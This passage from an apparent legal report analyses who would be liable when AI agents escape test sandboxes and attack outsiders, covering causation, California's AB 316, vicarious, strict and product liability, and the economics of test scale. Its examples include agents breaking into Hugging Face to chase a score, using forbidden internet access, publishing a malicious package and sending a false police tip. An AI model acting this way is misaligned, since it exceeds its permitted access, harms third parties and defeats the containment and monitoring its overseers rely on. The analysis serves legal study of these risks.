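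A missing monitor raises a further difficulty, because a monitor helps only if somebody acts on its alert. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the monitor would have caught the agents in time, and a 60% chance that staff would then have paused the run. The chance that the monitor would have prevented the attack is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, just short of the more-likely-than-not standard. The 60% might be too high, since OpenAI's staff let a run continue on June 27 after a genuine alert.

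However, a developer can't defend itself by arguing that its staff would have been careless anyway. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to come to a child who was struggling to breathe. The House of Lords accepted that the hospital couldn't escape liability by showing that the doctor would have come and then carelessly done nothing. If pausing the run was the only reasonable response to the alert, the court would assume that staff would have paused it, and the figure would return to 80%.

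### The boys on Brownsea Island

*Legal causation* limits how far responsibility extends. A careless party is no longer liable if a later act by someone else is so independent of the original carelessness that it *breaks the chain of causation*. A developer would argue that its AI agent's decision to attack a stranger was such an act.

The leading English case on escapes is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd*, decided by the House of Lords in 1970. In 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to Brownsea Island for a training exercise. The officers had orders to keep the offenders under control, but allegedly went to bed. Seven of the boys, five of whom had escaped from custody before, took a yacht and ran it into another. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

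The Home Office argued that nobody is responsible for what another person does, unless that person is their employee or acting on their behalf. Lord Reid replied that the owners were asking the Home Office to answer for its officers, not for the boys. The officers should have known that the boys would probably try to escape by boat and damage something. They were there to prevent this, so the boys' decision to do it was no excuse. A majority of the Lords held that the owners could sue if they proved these facts.

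Lord Reid didn't think it mattered whether the later act was innocent, careless or criminal, as long as it was likely. This is useful in AI cases because a court wouldn't have to settle what Claude believed about its surroundings, only how likely it was that an agent with orders to hack and an open connection would hack something real.

The developer also doesn't have to foresee which company the agent will attack. Lord Reid relied on a Scottish case from 1889 in which a showman advertised that a balloon would come down at a recreation ground. It landed in a nearby farmer's field, and a crowd rushed in to see it and ruined the crops. The showman couldn't have known which field the balloon would land in, but farmland surrounded the recreation ground.

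The test is demanding in another way, though, because Lord Reid required the later act to be "very likely to happen" and said a foreseeable possibility wasn't enough. Someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning, but probably won't win. Weinrib, in *Causation, Care and Criminals*, finds it startling that likelihood replaces foreseeability here, and notes that Lord Reid took the new test from only two cases.

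In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), the council's contractors broke a water main and undermined Mrs Lamb's house. While it stood empty, squatters moved in and did nearly £30,000 of damage. The Court of Appeal refused to make the council pay for that damage. The squatters' acts had little to do with the original carelessness, since people take care around water mains to prevent floods, not to keep out squatters. Containing a hacking agent is much closer to guarding the boys in *Dorset Yacht*, since the main reason to contain it is to stop it from attacking outsiders.

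As with criminal knowledge, the answer depends on whether one counts a single run or the whole programme. The whole programme seems the fairer measure here, at least for a fault such as a badly isolated server, which exposes outsiders to risk from every run.

OpenAI also had some evidence that its agents would stray from their assignments. In the ExploitGym paper, GPT-5.5 retrieved the hidden text in 210 tasks, but 90 of these successes didn't count because it had used a different flaw from the one assigned. It was still attacking the assigned target, though, which is very different from attacking a third party. The agents' unauthorised internet access in late May was a much better warning.

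### The American rule

American courts reach a similar result without requiring the act to be as likely. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, if a defendant's conduct is careless because someone might act in a certain way, that act doesn't relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is a crime.

New York's highest court applied this reasoning in *Kush v City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers with summer jobs at a school stole chemicals from a poorly secured laboratory and left them outside to collect later. An eight-year-old found the chemicals and was badly burned. The theft was deliberate, but the school was supposed to lock up the chemicals precisely because young people might take them.

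Under this rule, a developer already found careless will seldom escape liability by pointing to the agent's own choice. It has a better chance when the harm is of an unexpected kind. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Suppose an agent in a hacking test got online and sent such a tip, and the police arrested an innocent person. The developer could argue that it had to isolate the test to prevent break-ins, and that a false accusation is a different kind of danger.

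### Where the comparison fails

An AI agent differs from a boy in custody in ways that mostly hurt the developer. Lord Reid contrasted human acts with chains of events in which every link is inanimate. If a court classes the agent as a machine, no person has intervened, and the claimant needs to show only that the kind of harm was foreseeable. If the court treats the agent's choice like a human one, the claimant has to meet the tougher test of likelihood. To get the tougher test applied, the developer would have to argue that its model is more like a person than a machine, which most developers would probably be reluctant to do in court.

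The Home Office also hadn't formed the boys' characters, whereas OpenAI trained its research model to be persistent, and its training had rewarded an agent for breaking into the place where an answer was stored. If the defendant's own training produced part of the agent's inclination to attack, it is hard to describe the attack as an independent event.

Distance is an obstacle for claimants. Lord Diplock, another of the judges in *Dorset Yacht*, thought the officers owed a duty only to people with property near the place of escape that the boys might take or damage while getting away. He reasoned that everyone runs some risk from criminals, so it would be arbitrary to compensate a distant victim just because the criminal had escaped from custody. Nobody on the internet is nearby in this sense. Hugging Face could say that it was an obvious target, because it hosts the sort of data that agents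 taking an AI test would look for. The company that Claude found after scanning about 9,000 targets had no such connection with the test. But a court might well abandon the limit for AI agents, since they don't have to travel to do damage and people don't already face a comparable risk from hacking agents that are lawfully at large.

A developer could also argue, on public policy grounds, that liability will discourage companies from testing dangerous abilities. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in 1955, when it refused to hold the state liable for an escaped prisoner partly because it feared that prison staff would stop experimenting with low-security work. Lord Reid replied that British civil servants were "made of sterner stuff". However, New York's legislature had chosen to allow outside work for prisoners, whereas OpenAI itself chose the sandbox it used.

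### California's AB 316

California has abolished the simplest version of the defence that the AI acted on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, in force since January 1, 2026. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section isn't limited to released products, so it should cover internal tests. An evaluator that runs someone else's model also seems to be using AI, and so would be covered too.

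Under the rest of the section, the defendant may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may show that another "person or entity" was at fault. Jones Walker, a law firm, calls the statute narrow and stresses that it doesn't create strict liability. Baker Botts, another firm, says some AI developers had already tried the barred argument.

If California law applied to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that the model chose to attack. It could still argue that no reasonable company would have expected a model to get through the rebuilt server. The case is harder if a developer argues that the agent's decision was so extraordinary that it broke the chain of causation. The section allows arguments about causation, but this one also treats the AI's autonomous act as the real cause, which the section forbids. A sensible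 court would probably let the developer show how unlikely the behaviour was, but not let it use the machine's choice as an excuse.

A developer also should not be able to have the jury assign, say, 30% of the fault to the model. The model isn't a person, and if it counted as an "entity" that could share fault, the developer could use the barred defence that the AI acted on its own to reduce its liability.

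### If an employee had done it

An employer is much more exposed to liability when an employee does damage than an AI developer is when its system does. Under *vicarious liability*, a company has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully it hired, trained and supervised that person. Weil's *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* argues that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be liable. That liability would not depend on what counts as a reasonable sandbox.

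Vicarious liability for AI would also help victims whose loss is purely financial. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts saying intelligent-sounding things about the market. A listener who loses money by following the parrot's advice can't sue the trader, because people generally have no duty to protect strangers from financial loss. Existing negligence law treats the developer of a model that defrauds people the same way. That seems wrong, and Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability would largely fix it.

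Weil concedes that current law doesn't allow vicarious liability for an AI agent's actions. An AI agent isn't an employee. The doctrine also requires a wrong committed by somebody else, and a system without legal duties can't commit one. Courts sometimes hold the company liable on other grounds. Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, cites *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California held that a supplier of hiring software could be liable for discrimination by its AI tools. But the court treated the supplier itself as acting for the employers, so it didn't have to decide whether software can do wrong.

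Legislators could avoid the second objection with a legal fiction. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes one in which a court asks whether a human who did the same things would have broken the law. People already talk this way when they call a king's act unlawful even though he is immune from prosecution. The essay recommends giving AI agents real duties instead, because they may think and act so differently from people that the comparison fails. The Hugging Face attack would be hard to judge under either approach, because about 700 agents took part and some may have only passed on a stolen password.

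Whether an AI can act intentionally is an easier question than it looks. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told AFP (in a report carried by eNCA) that courts probably aren't ready to find intention in anything that isn't human. But Ramakrishnan thinks an agent that pursues ends in service of its goals can have intentions in the sense that matters, whether or not it is conscious. Carelessness is harder to define. If a general-purpose assistant runs a house and burns it down, there is no obvious group of people or other AI systems to compare it with when deciding what counts as "reasonable" performance.

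Vicarious liability could also produce odd results, because it covers only what an employee does as part of the job. A nightclub has to pay if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to beat up a romantic rival. Weil therefore thinks OpenAI would be liable for the Hugging Face attack if tort law applied to AI systems, because the agents were pursuing the high score OpenAI had asked for. The developer would probably not be liable if a model attacked someone in pursuit of a goal that it had picked up in training and that nobody intended, even though that failure is more alarming. Lawyers would also have to argue about motives, which are particularly hard to establish for agents that set their tasks aside to collect whatever might be useful.

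The Anthropic incidents expose a different gap in vicarious liability. A human tester who believed, as Claude did at first, that the test was an offline simulation might have done nothing wrong. The employer would then have no employee's wrong to answer for, even though it had supplied the false information. Ramakrishnan argues more generally that the developer's conduct should decide the case, whether or not the model behaved reasonably. If vicarious liability is used at all, that is a good reason to use it alongside negligence rather than in place of it.

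Without either doctrine, some victims will get nothing. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The bill would still require proof that the company failed, so it is closer to negligence than to the rule for employees.

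### Who else may have to pay

Several companies usually contribute to a containment failure. AB 316 rules out one defense, but Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that it doesn't specify how a court should divide responsibility among those involved. Yao also doubts that foreseeability can settle the division. It may be foreseeable that AI agents will misbehave in general, but that doesn't show whether the developer or the user should pay more.

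An *outside evaluator* that builds a test environment has to build it with reasonable care. Irregular built the environments in Anthropic's three incidents and also tests models for Meta. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for giving a Meta model internet access during a test. If Irregular knew about one of these cases before another happened, it would bear much more of the blame for the later one.

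A company is generally liable for an employee's carelessness but not for an independent contractor's. American courts make an exception for work that is dangerous by nature unless people take special precautions, and a claimant would argue that letting an AI hack without its usual safeguards is such work. Anthropic would be liable for its own failure to check in either case, and for Irregular's mistakes too if the argument succeeded.

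Ramakrishnan would hold for-profit testing firms liable for serious failures but suggests that non-profit safety testers might need immunity. Few non-profits would test a model if doing so risked bankruptcy.

The *maker of flawed software* is liable in negligence only if reasonable testing would have found the flaw. The flaws in OpenAI's package server were unknown until some of the most capable hacking models found them, which makes carelessness hard to prove. A *host*, such as a cloud provider or software registry, is less directly involved in the harm. The public registry where Claude published its malicious package removed it automatically within about an hour. The case against a host would be much stronger if it kept supplying computing power after clear evidence that a customer's agents were attacking people.

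After release, the question of responsibility also involves the *deployer*, the business that puts the agent to work, and the individual user. In Australia, according to Axios, a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, presumably expecting it to join a waiting list. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos and woke up to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would use the record of instructions and actions to find where the agent departed from its assigned task.

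A business can do more to prevent this than an individual can. Lee and Ramsden (2026), in *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment*, point out that deployers control the environment and can leave the guardrails on, limit outgoing traffic and watch what the agent does. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

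Finally, the *victim* may have been careless. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes people responsible for harm caused by their lack of ordinary care, except so far as the injured person brought it on themselves (California Legislature, 2025). In England and most American states, courts reduce a careless victim's damages in proportion to its fault, though a few states still award it nothing. Anthropic reports that Claude got in by basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords and reading credentials from a debugging page that its owner had left exposed. Hugging Face is harder to blame for the 14 sets of credentials that agents found in a public dataset, because those credentials belonged to its users.

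### A worked division

Suppose an agent with Claude's instructions breaks into a company through a weak password. The company spends $2 million investigating and rebuilding its systems, and the law lets it recover this kind of loss. A court might divide the fault as follows, though another court could easily move any of these figures by ten or fifteen points.

| Party | Main failure | Share | Amount |
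|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ran a hacking model without its usual safeguards, told it that it was offline, and neither checked the connection nor watched the logs | 50% | $1,000,000 |
| Evaluator | Left the connection open and gave the fictional target the name of a real website | 35% | $700,000 |
| Victim | Protected live data with a weak password | 15% | $300,000 |

The developer has the largest share because it knew the most about the model and could have checked the connection in an afternoon. The evaluator's share is also large because it built the environment. The victim's share is small because its weak password endangered mainly its own data, and it had no way of knowing about the test. Software makers and hosts have no share because their products and services were not at fault in this example.

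The victim can therefore recover $1.7 million in total. For financial losses like these, California makes careless defendants *jointly and severally liable*, so the victim can collect the whole $1.7 million from whichever defendant it prefers. If it chooses the developer, the developer can then claim $700,000 from the evaluator. Many other states make each defendant pay only its own share. The difference matters when the evaluator is a small company that can pay, say, only $200,000:

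| Situation | Victim bears | Developer bears | Evaluator bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| Evaluator has $200,000, joint liability | $300,000 | $1,500,000 | $200,000 |
| Evaluator has $200,000, separate shares | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Evaluator has promised to cover all the developer's losses and can pay | $300,000 | $0 | $1,700,000 |
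| Contract caps what the evaluator owes the developer at $500,000, and the victim collects from the developer | $300,000 | $1,200,000 | $500,000 |

In the last two situations, a contract decides who bears the loss in the end. An *indemnity*, a promise to cover someone else's losses, moves the cost between the companies that signed the contract, but it doesn't bind the victim, who never agreed to it. The victim can still sue the developer for $1.7 million, and the $500,000 cap wouldn't protect the evaluator if the victim sued it directly. If the evaluator goes bankrupt, the developer's indemnity is worth very little.

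Courts also limit what liability companies can shift by contract. Under California law, for example, a contract generally can't free a company from responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate harm, and judges read an indemnity narrowly if it would make one party pay for the other's carelessness.

A contract can change each party's percentage of the blame by stating who does what. If the evaluator had promised in writing to test every outgoing connection and send the developer the results, a court would probably put more of the blame on the evaluator for skipping the test. But if the developer had then started the runs without receiving any results, much of the blame would shift back to the developer. In the Anthropic case, a sentence in the contract naming the person who had to check the connection would have helped the three victims more than any indemnity.

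## Liability without proof of carelessness

In every claim described so far, the victim has to prove that somebody was careless. That would be hard after an escape like the one on September 20, 2026, when an OpenAI model reached the live internet weeks after the company strengthened its safeguards. Under strict liability, good containment is no defence, and the victim doesn't have to prove that a better sandbox or monitor would have prevented the harm.

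English and American law impose strict liability on people who keep certain dangerous things, and have separate rules for defective products. Many of these rules are older than computers, so lawyers disagree about how far courts or legislators should extend them to AI.

### Can an AI agent escape from land?

In 1860 and 1861, water from a new reservoir built for the mill owner John Rylands in Lancashire flooded a nearby coal mine. The workmen had found five old shafts in the reservoir's bed, but nobody realised that they were poorly filled or connected with the mine. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords made Rylands pay the mine's owner anyway. The court held that anyone who keeps on their land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" does so at their own peril. Two burst dams had killed more than 300 people in the years before the decision, and UK Human Rights Blog suggests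 that this influenced the judges.

The shafts closely resemble the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server. Rylands was held liable even though he didn't know about the shafts, whereas the same kind of ignorance might protect OpenAI from a negligence claim. According to UK Human Rights Blog, an escaped agent able to conspire with other agents is also certainly likely to do mischief. But English judges have narrowed the rule so much since 1868 that it would probably not help a company whose computers an agent had broken into.

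In *Read v Lyons* (1947), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent from a tannery seeped into the ground for years and reached a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The water company lost because nobody could have foreseen that kind of damage at the time of the spills. As in negligence, only the type of harm has to be foreseeable.

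*Transco v Stockport* (2003) narrowed the rule further. A council's water pipe, which supplied a block of flats, leaked and washed away the embankment under a gas main. Transco, the gas company, spent about £94,000 protecting the main and recovered none of it. The House of Lords held that the rule covers only an extraordinary use of land that creates an exceptionally high risk if something escapes. Piping water to the flats met neither condition. The judges also confirmed that the rule protects rights over land and doesn't cover personal injury.

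Testing a hacking agent without its filters might well count as extraordinary and exceptionally risky. Since July 2026, developers can hardly claim that a break-in is an unforeseeable kind of harm. The requirements about land and escape are much harder to meet.

The rule can apply even when what escapes isn't solid. In 1902 the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, accepted that it could apply to electric current, which had leaked from Cape Town's tramways and disturbed messages on an undersea telegraph cable. But the telegraph company lost, because the current had not damaged the cable and had disturbed the messages only because the equipment was so sensitive. If an agent read a company's data without changing it, the company would be in a similar position.

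It is also unclear what escapes when an agent breaks out. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire at a tyre-fitting business spread to the premises next door. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim under *Rylands* because the tyres the business had brought onto its land had not escaped. OpenAI has not reported that any model's weights left its computers in July, so it could argue that only commands went out. The rule would fit much better if a model copied its own weights to someone else's server.

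Even then, the victim would need rights over the land affected. A business that rents server space from a cloud provider usually has no such rights. The provider may have them but might not have lost anything.

Courts could create a modified rule for AI. UK Human Rights Blog gives a reason for one, that a victim may be unable to find out what went wrong inside an AI system, but calls it unlikely because victims could sue for negligence over most of the reported incidents. Australia's highest court abolished the *Rylands* rule in 1994 and left such cases to negligence. The practical difference between strict liability and negligence may be smaller than it sounds. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) observes that English courts, which dislike strict liability, tend to demand so much care in these cases that liability becomes almost inevitable.

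### Tigers, elephants and horses

If a pet tiger bites a neighbour, its owner has to pay, however strong the cage was. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developers of the most advanced AI should be liable in much the same way.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes a statute for AI agents similar to England's Animals Act 1971. The Act makes the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species strictly liable for any damage it does. A species is dangerous if it isn't commonly domesticated in the British Isles and fully grown animals are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained. For other animals, such as dogs and horses, the keeper is strictly liable only for damage caused by a dangerous characteristic that the keeper knew about and that is either unusual for the species or appears only at particular times or in particular circumstances.

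If an animal belongs to a dangerous species, its individual temperament doesn't affect liability. In a 1957 case, before the Act, a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The judge thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but the circus had to pay because elephants in general are dangerous. If a statute classed hacking models without filters as a dangerous species, Anthropic couldn't avoid liability by showing that its newest model had behaved better than the older ones.

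The rule for ordinary animals may suit AI agents better. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened a group of horses at night. They broke out of a properly fenced field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with a car and seriously injured the driver. The owners hadn't been careless, but the House of Lords held them liable by three votes to two, because horses bolt like this only in particular circumstances, such as when terrified, and the owners knew that.

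Similarly, OpenAI's agents were most likely to look for forbidden access when stuck on tasks that seemed impossible. Under the Animals Act, a keeper is also liable if an employee in charge of the animal knew about the characteristic. By analogy, it might be enough that some of OpenAI's staff had seen agents using forbidden internet access in May, even if the company's leaders did not know.

Krook would make the *user* the keeper, liable only if they knew the agent was dangerous, for example because it lacked safeguards. Krook concedes that this would excuse a user whose agent had never misbehaved before. A developer testing its own agent is both owner and user, so it would be the keeper under any sensible definition. It might often remain a keeper after release, because the Act treats anyone who owns or possesses an animal as a keeper, and customers of the leading developers mostly use models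 that stay under the developer's control.

### Abnormally dangerous activities in the United States

American courts developed *Rylands* into a broader doctrine of *abnormally dangerous* (or ultrahazardous) activities. The judge decides whether an activity qualifies, usually by weighing six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A victim might ask a court to apply the doctrine to testing a model's hacking ability with its usual safeguards turned off.

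The first factor is a high degree of risk to other people, their land or their belongings. Break-ins were rare in Anthropic's evaluation runs, at about one in 23,500, but developers run thousands of these tests. A court that considered the whole testing programme might well find the risk high.

The court would then consider how serious the harm is likely to be. The known victims in 2026 mainly had to investigate intrusions and secure their systems. A similar agent could do far more damage inside a hospital's or a power company's network, but the claimant would need evidence that this was a realistic danger.

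The next factor, often the decisive one, is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the clean-up cost nearly $1 million. A federal appeals court refused to hold the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical strictly liable. The chemical hadn't corroded the tank, and the court blamed the leak on carelessness, which negligence law can deal with.

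A developer would say the same about the open connection at Anthropic's testing partner, which a simple check would have revealed. Oddly, the more obvious a developer's mistake was, the stronger its argument against strict liability. The September 20 breach would help a claimant more because it happened despite OpenAI's new safeguards, although the model still got out through a misconfiguration that somebody could have found.

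The fourth factor is whether the activity is common. In *Luthringer v Moore* (1948), an exterminator's cyanide gas spread through a building and poisoned a man who worked in its pharmacy. The California Supreme Court held the exterminator strictly liable. Exterminators used the gas routinely, but very few people were exterminators. Testing the most capable hacking models is uncommon in the same sense. Weil considers it clear that training and deploying the most advanced models is uncommon too, given the computing power required. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, which would weaken this argument over time.

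The court would also ask whether the location was suitable. Blasting in a remote quarry is less objectionable than blasting in a city. For an AI agent, the network matters more than the physical location. Testing an agent on a sealed network is likewise less objectionable than testing it on one with a route to the internet.

Finally, the court would compare the activity's value to the community with its dangers. Tests without safeguards show what a model could do if someone misused it, so a developer would have a good argument, at least if the test required the safeguards to be off.

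The newer *Restatement (Third)* reduces all this to two requirements. The activity must be uncommon, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of *physical* harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil expects the second requirement to be the key issue.

On the facts of 2026, a claimant would probably lose under either version, because the harm was mostly to data and fairly ordinary precautions could have prevented much of it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally hesitant to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which includes storing explosives in populated areas.

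Even if an activity is on the list, the defendant is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes it abnormally dangerous. In a 1954 case from Washington State, blasting frightened a farmer's mink, and the mothers killed their young. The blasting company wasn't strictly liable, because blasting is abnormally dangerous due to flying rock and shock waves, not because it frightens animals. A developer whose agent sent the police a false tip could similarly argue that this isn't the kind of harm that makes AI agents abnormally dangerous. Alexander and colleagues point to the wider difficulty that AI's harms, unlike dynamite's, don't fall within predictable limits.

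### Should courts or legislators extend the doctrine?

In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that courts could extend the doctrine to advanced AI. Developers say their models are rapidly getting better at hacking, and guardrails are bound to be imperfect. Some risk will therefore remain however careful everyone is, as with blasting or nuclear waste. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research. Porcaro suggests that a victim might be able to collect the whole loss from either the company hosting a model or its user.

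Porcaro admits that this isn't a "slam-dunk", because courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not stolen data or lost money. Courts would have to extend the doctrine less if an agent disabled hospital equipment and a patient died.

Porcaro also calls the Hugging Face attack a perfect example of an ultrahazardous activity. It is a better example of avoidable risk, because OpenAI could have taken ordinary precautions. The argument that the risk is unavoidable will become stronger if agents keep escaping from sandboxes that independent experts have tested and approved.

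Courts also generally refuse to impose strict liability for selling something dangerous, such as a gun, because the danger lies in how people use it. This might protect a developer whose customer misuses a released model, but it wouldn't apply to the developer's own tests, because there the developer is using the model itself.

Ramakrishnan also points out that if strict liability applied only to abnormally dangerous abilities, courts would have to decide which abilities qualify. An agent's ability to attack a power grid without help presumably would. It is less clear whether the ability to find flaws in sophisticated code would, or the ability to find them in simple code. Ramakrishnan thinks a court could draw the line only by comparing risks and benefits, as it would under negligence. For containment, the line could instead depend on the activity, such as running any model above a set level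 of hacking ability with its filters off. Someone would still have to choose that level, but legislators could do so in advance by statute.

Strict liability could also make developers less willing to collect evidence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it does, the victims of a later cyberattack may never be able to prove that the attacker used that model, which helps the developer avoid liability. A court applying negligence can partly offset this advantage by treating the riskier form of release as careless. A court applying strict liability can't, because the developer's care is irrelevant and the victim mostly has to prove causation. Developers could also make causation harder to prove by keeping fewer logs of their tests. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had attacked it, so a strict rule would work much better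 alongside a legal duty to keep records.

Legislators could settle some of these doubts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would declare the development, training and release of the most advanced models abnormally dangerous. Developers couldn't argue that a model acted on its own or make their business customers cover the bill. However, the strict rule would apply only to catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

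- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of property damage in a year
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

On the known facts, none of the companies attacked in 2026 could have used the bill to claim damages without proving negligence. It would reserve that easier claim for disasters that might be too big for a developer to pay for.

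### Defective products

Product liability, often called strict, still requires the victim to prove that the product was defective, which usually involves judging how safe it should have been. UK Human Rights Blog therefore calls the British and European rules a "qualified" strict liability.

The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules in Directive 2024/2853, which covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. A model already on sale by that date, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially.

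Only individuals harmed by a product can claim under the directive, including bystanders who never bought it. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. As a company, Hugging Face could not claim under it, even if OpenAI's agents had been a product on sale in Europe.

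Suppose a developer launches a household agent in January 2027. Its owner asks it to free up storage space, and it gets into a neighbour's computer and deletes ten years of family photographs. The neighbour can claim against the developer despite never having dealt with it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, how it affects other products connected to it, whether it can learn after it goes on sale, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. The directive's introduction adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The developer therefore couldn't rely on the agent's unpredictability as a defence. The neighbour could argue that the defect was the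 lack of any barrier to keep the agent out of other people's computers.

The directive also makes the case easier to prove. Once the neighbour has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, with protection for trade secrets. The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The developer fails to disclose the evidence.
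- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the technology is so complex that the neighbour would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or its link to the damage, the neighbour need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove it. This defence is similar to the hospital's argument about the cracked ampoules in *Roe*.

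An unreleased model may fall outside the directive. The manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it there commercially, and putting it into service means using it there for the first time in a commercial activity. A developer whose research model escapes from a test in California has done neither. This defence might fail if the developer used an unreleased model for commercial work at an office in Dublin.

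The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have given claimants similar help with disclosure and proof in fault-based claims. According to UK Human Rights Blog, it would have covered all harm from AI, not just harm to consumers. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into has to rely on the ordinary law of the country concerned.

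The UK still has its Consumer Protection Act 1987. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the Act's definition of a product excludes software. If that is right, the neighbour in the example would have no product liability claim in Britain against a developer that supplied only software. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, is reviewing the Act and may consider how it treats software.

In the United States, product liability also requires a sale or other distribution, and it is unsettled whether software counts as a product. However, Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 decision in which a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as one. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would designate the most advanced models as products and make the adequacy of their control mechanisms a factor in deciding whether they are defective.

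### Whether to run the test at all

Negligence law gives a developer good reason to meet the standard of care, but little reason to worry about the risk that remains once it has done so. Under strict liability the developer also pays for harm resulting from that remaining risk, so it has to consider whether the test is worth running, and on what scale.

Economists call this the difference between the level of *care* and the level of *activity*. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury find a careful driver negligent for choosing it. If drivers had to pay for every accident, the truck driver would take the long route only if the view was worth more than the added risk. Similarly, a court in a negligence case would ask whether OpenAI's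 sandbox was good enough for tens of thousands of runs, but would be unlikely to ask whether a tenth as many runs would have been enough.

Suppose a developer can run a full hacking test or a smaller version with simulated targets. Reasonable containment costs $2 million for either, and an escape would cost outsiders $500 million. The chance of an escape is 1% for the full test and 0.1% for the smaller one.

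| | Full test | Smaller test |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the developer | $4 million | $3 million |
| Cost of containment | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $5 million | $0.5 million |
| Developer's net gain under negligence | $2 million | $1 million |
| Developer's net gain under strict liability | −$3 million | $0.5 million |

Under negligence, the developer runs the full test. It has taken reasonable care, so other people bear the $5 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for any harm it caused, so it runs the smaller test, which is better for society on these figures.

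Strict liability can lead to the wrong choice when the test also benefits the public. Suppose the full test reveals software flaws whose repair is worth $10 million to other people, while the smaller one reveals $1 million worth. After all costs, the full test is worth $7 million to society and the smaller one $1.5 million. A strictly liable developer would still choose the smaller test, because the developer pays for all the harm but doesn't receive the $10 million. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main objections to strict liability.

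Weil and the economist Steven Shavell reply that governments should keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change the developer's choice between particular options, and that a precise one would take a lot of expertise to run. This is a serious problem for a released model with millions of uses, but less so for hacking tests, because there are only a few leading developers and a government that wants a particular test could pay for it directly.

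Negligence law covers the most reckless tests, those too dangerous to run in any sandbox, but a jury would find it much harder to say that a careful developer had run too many tests. Strict liability leaves the developer to decide how many to run, and the developer knows more than a court about the value of each one.

The calculation works only if the developer expects to pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that beyond a certain point, more liability would make developers do less without making them more careful. It proposes strict liability with a cap, as in the nuclear industry, partly so that insurers can cover the risk. But if the cap in the example were $100 million, the developer's expected payment for the full test would fall from $5 million to $1 million, and the developer would go back to choosing the full test.

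## Proof, damages and insurance

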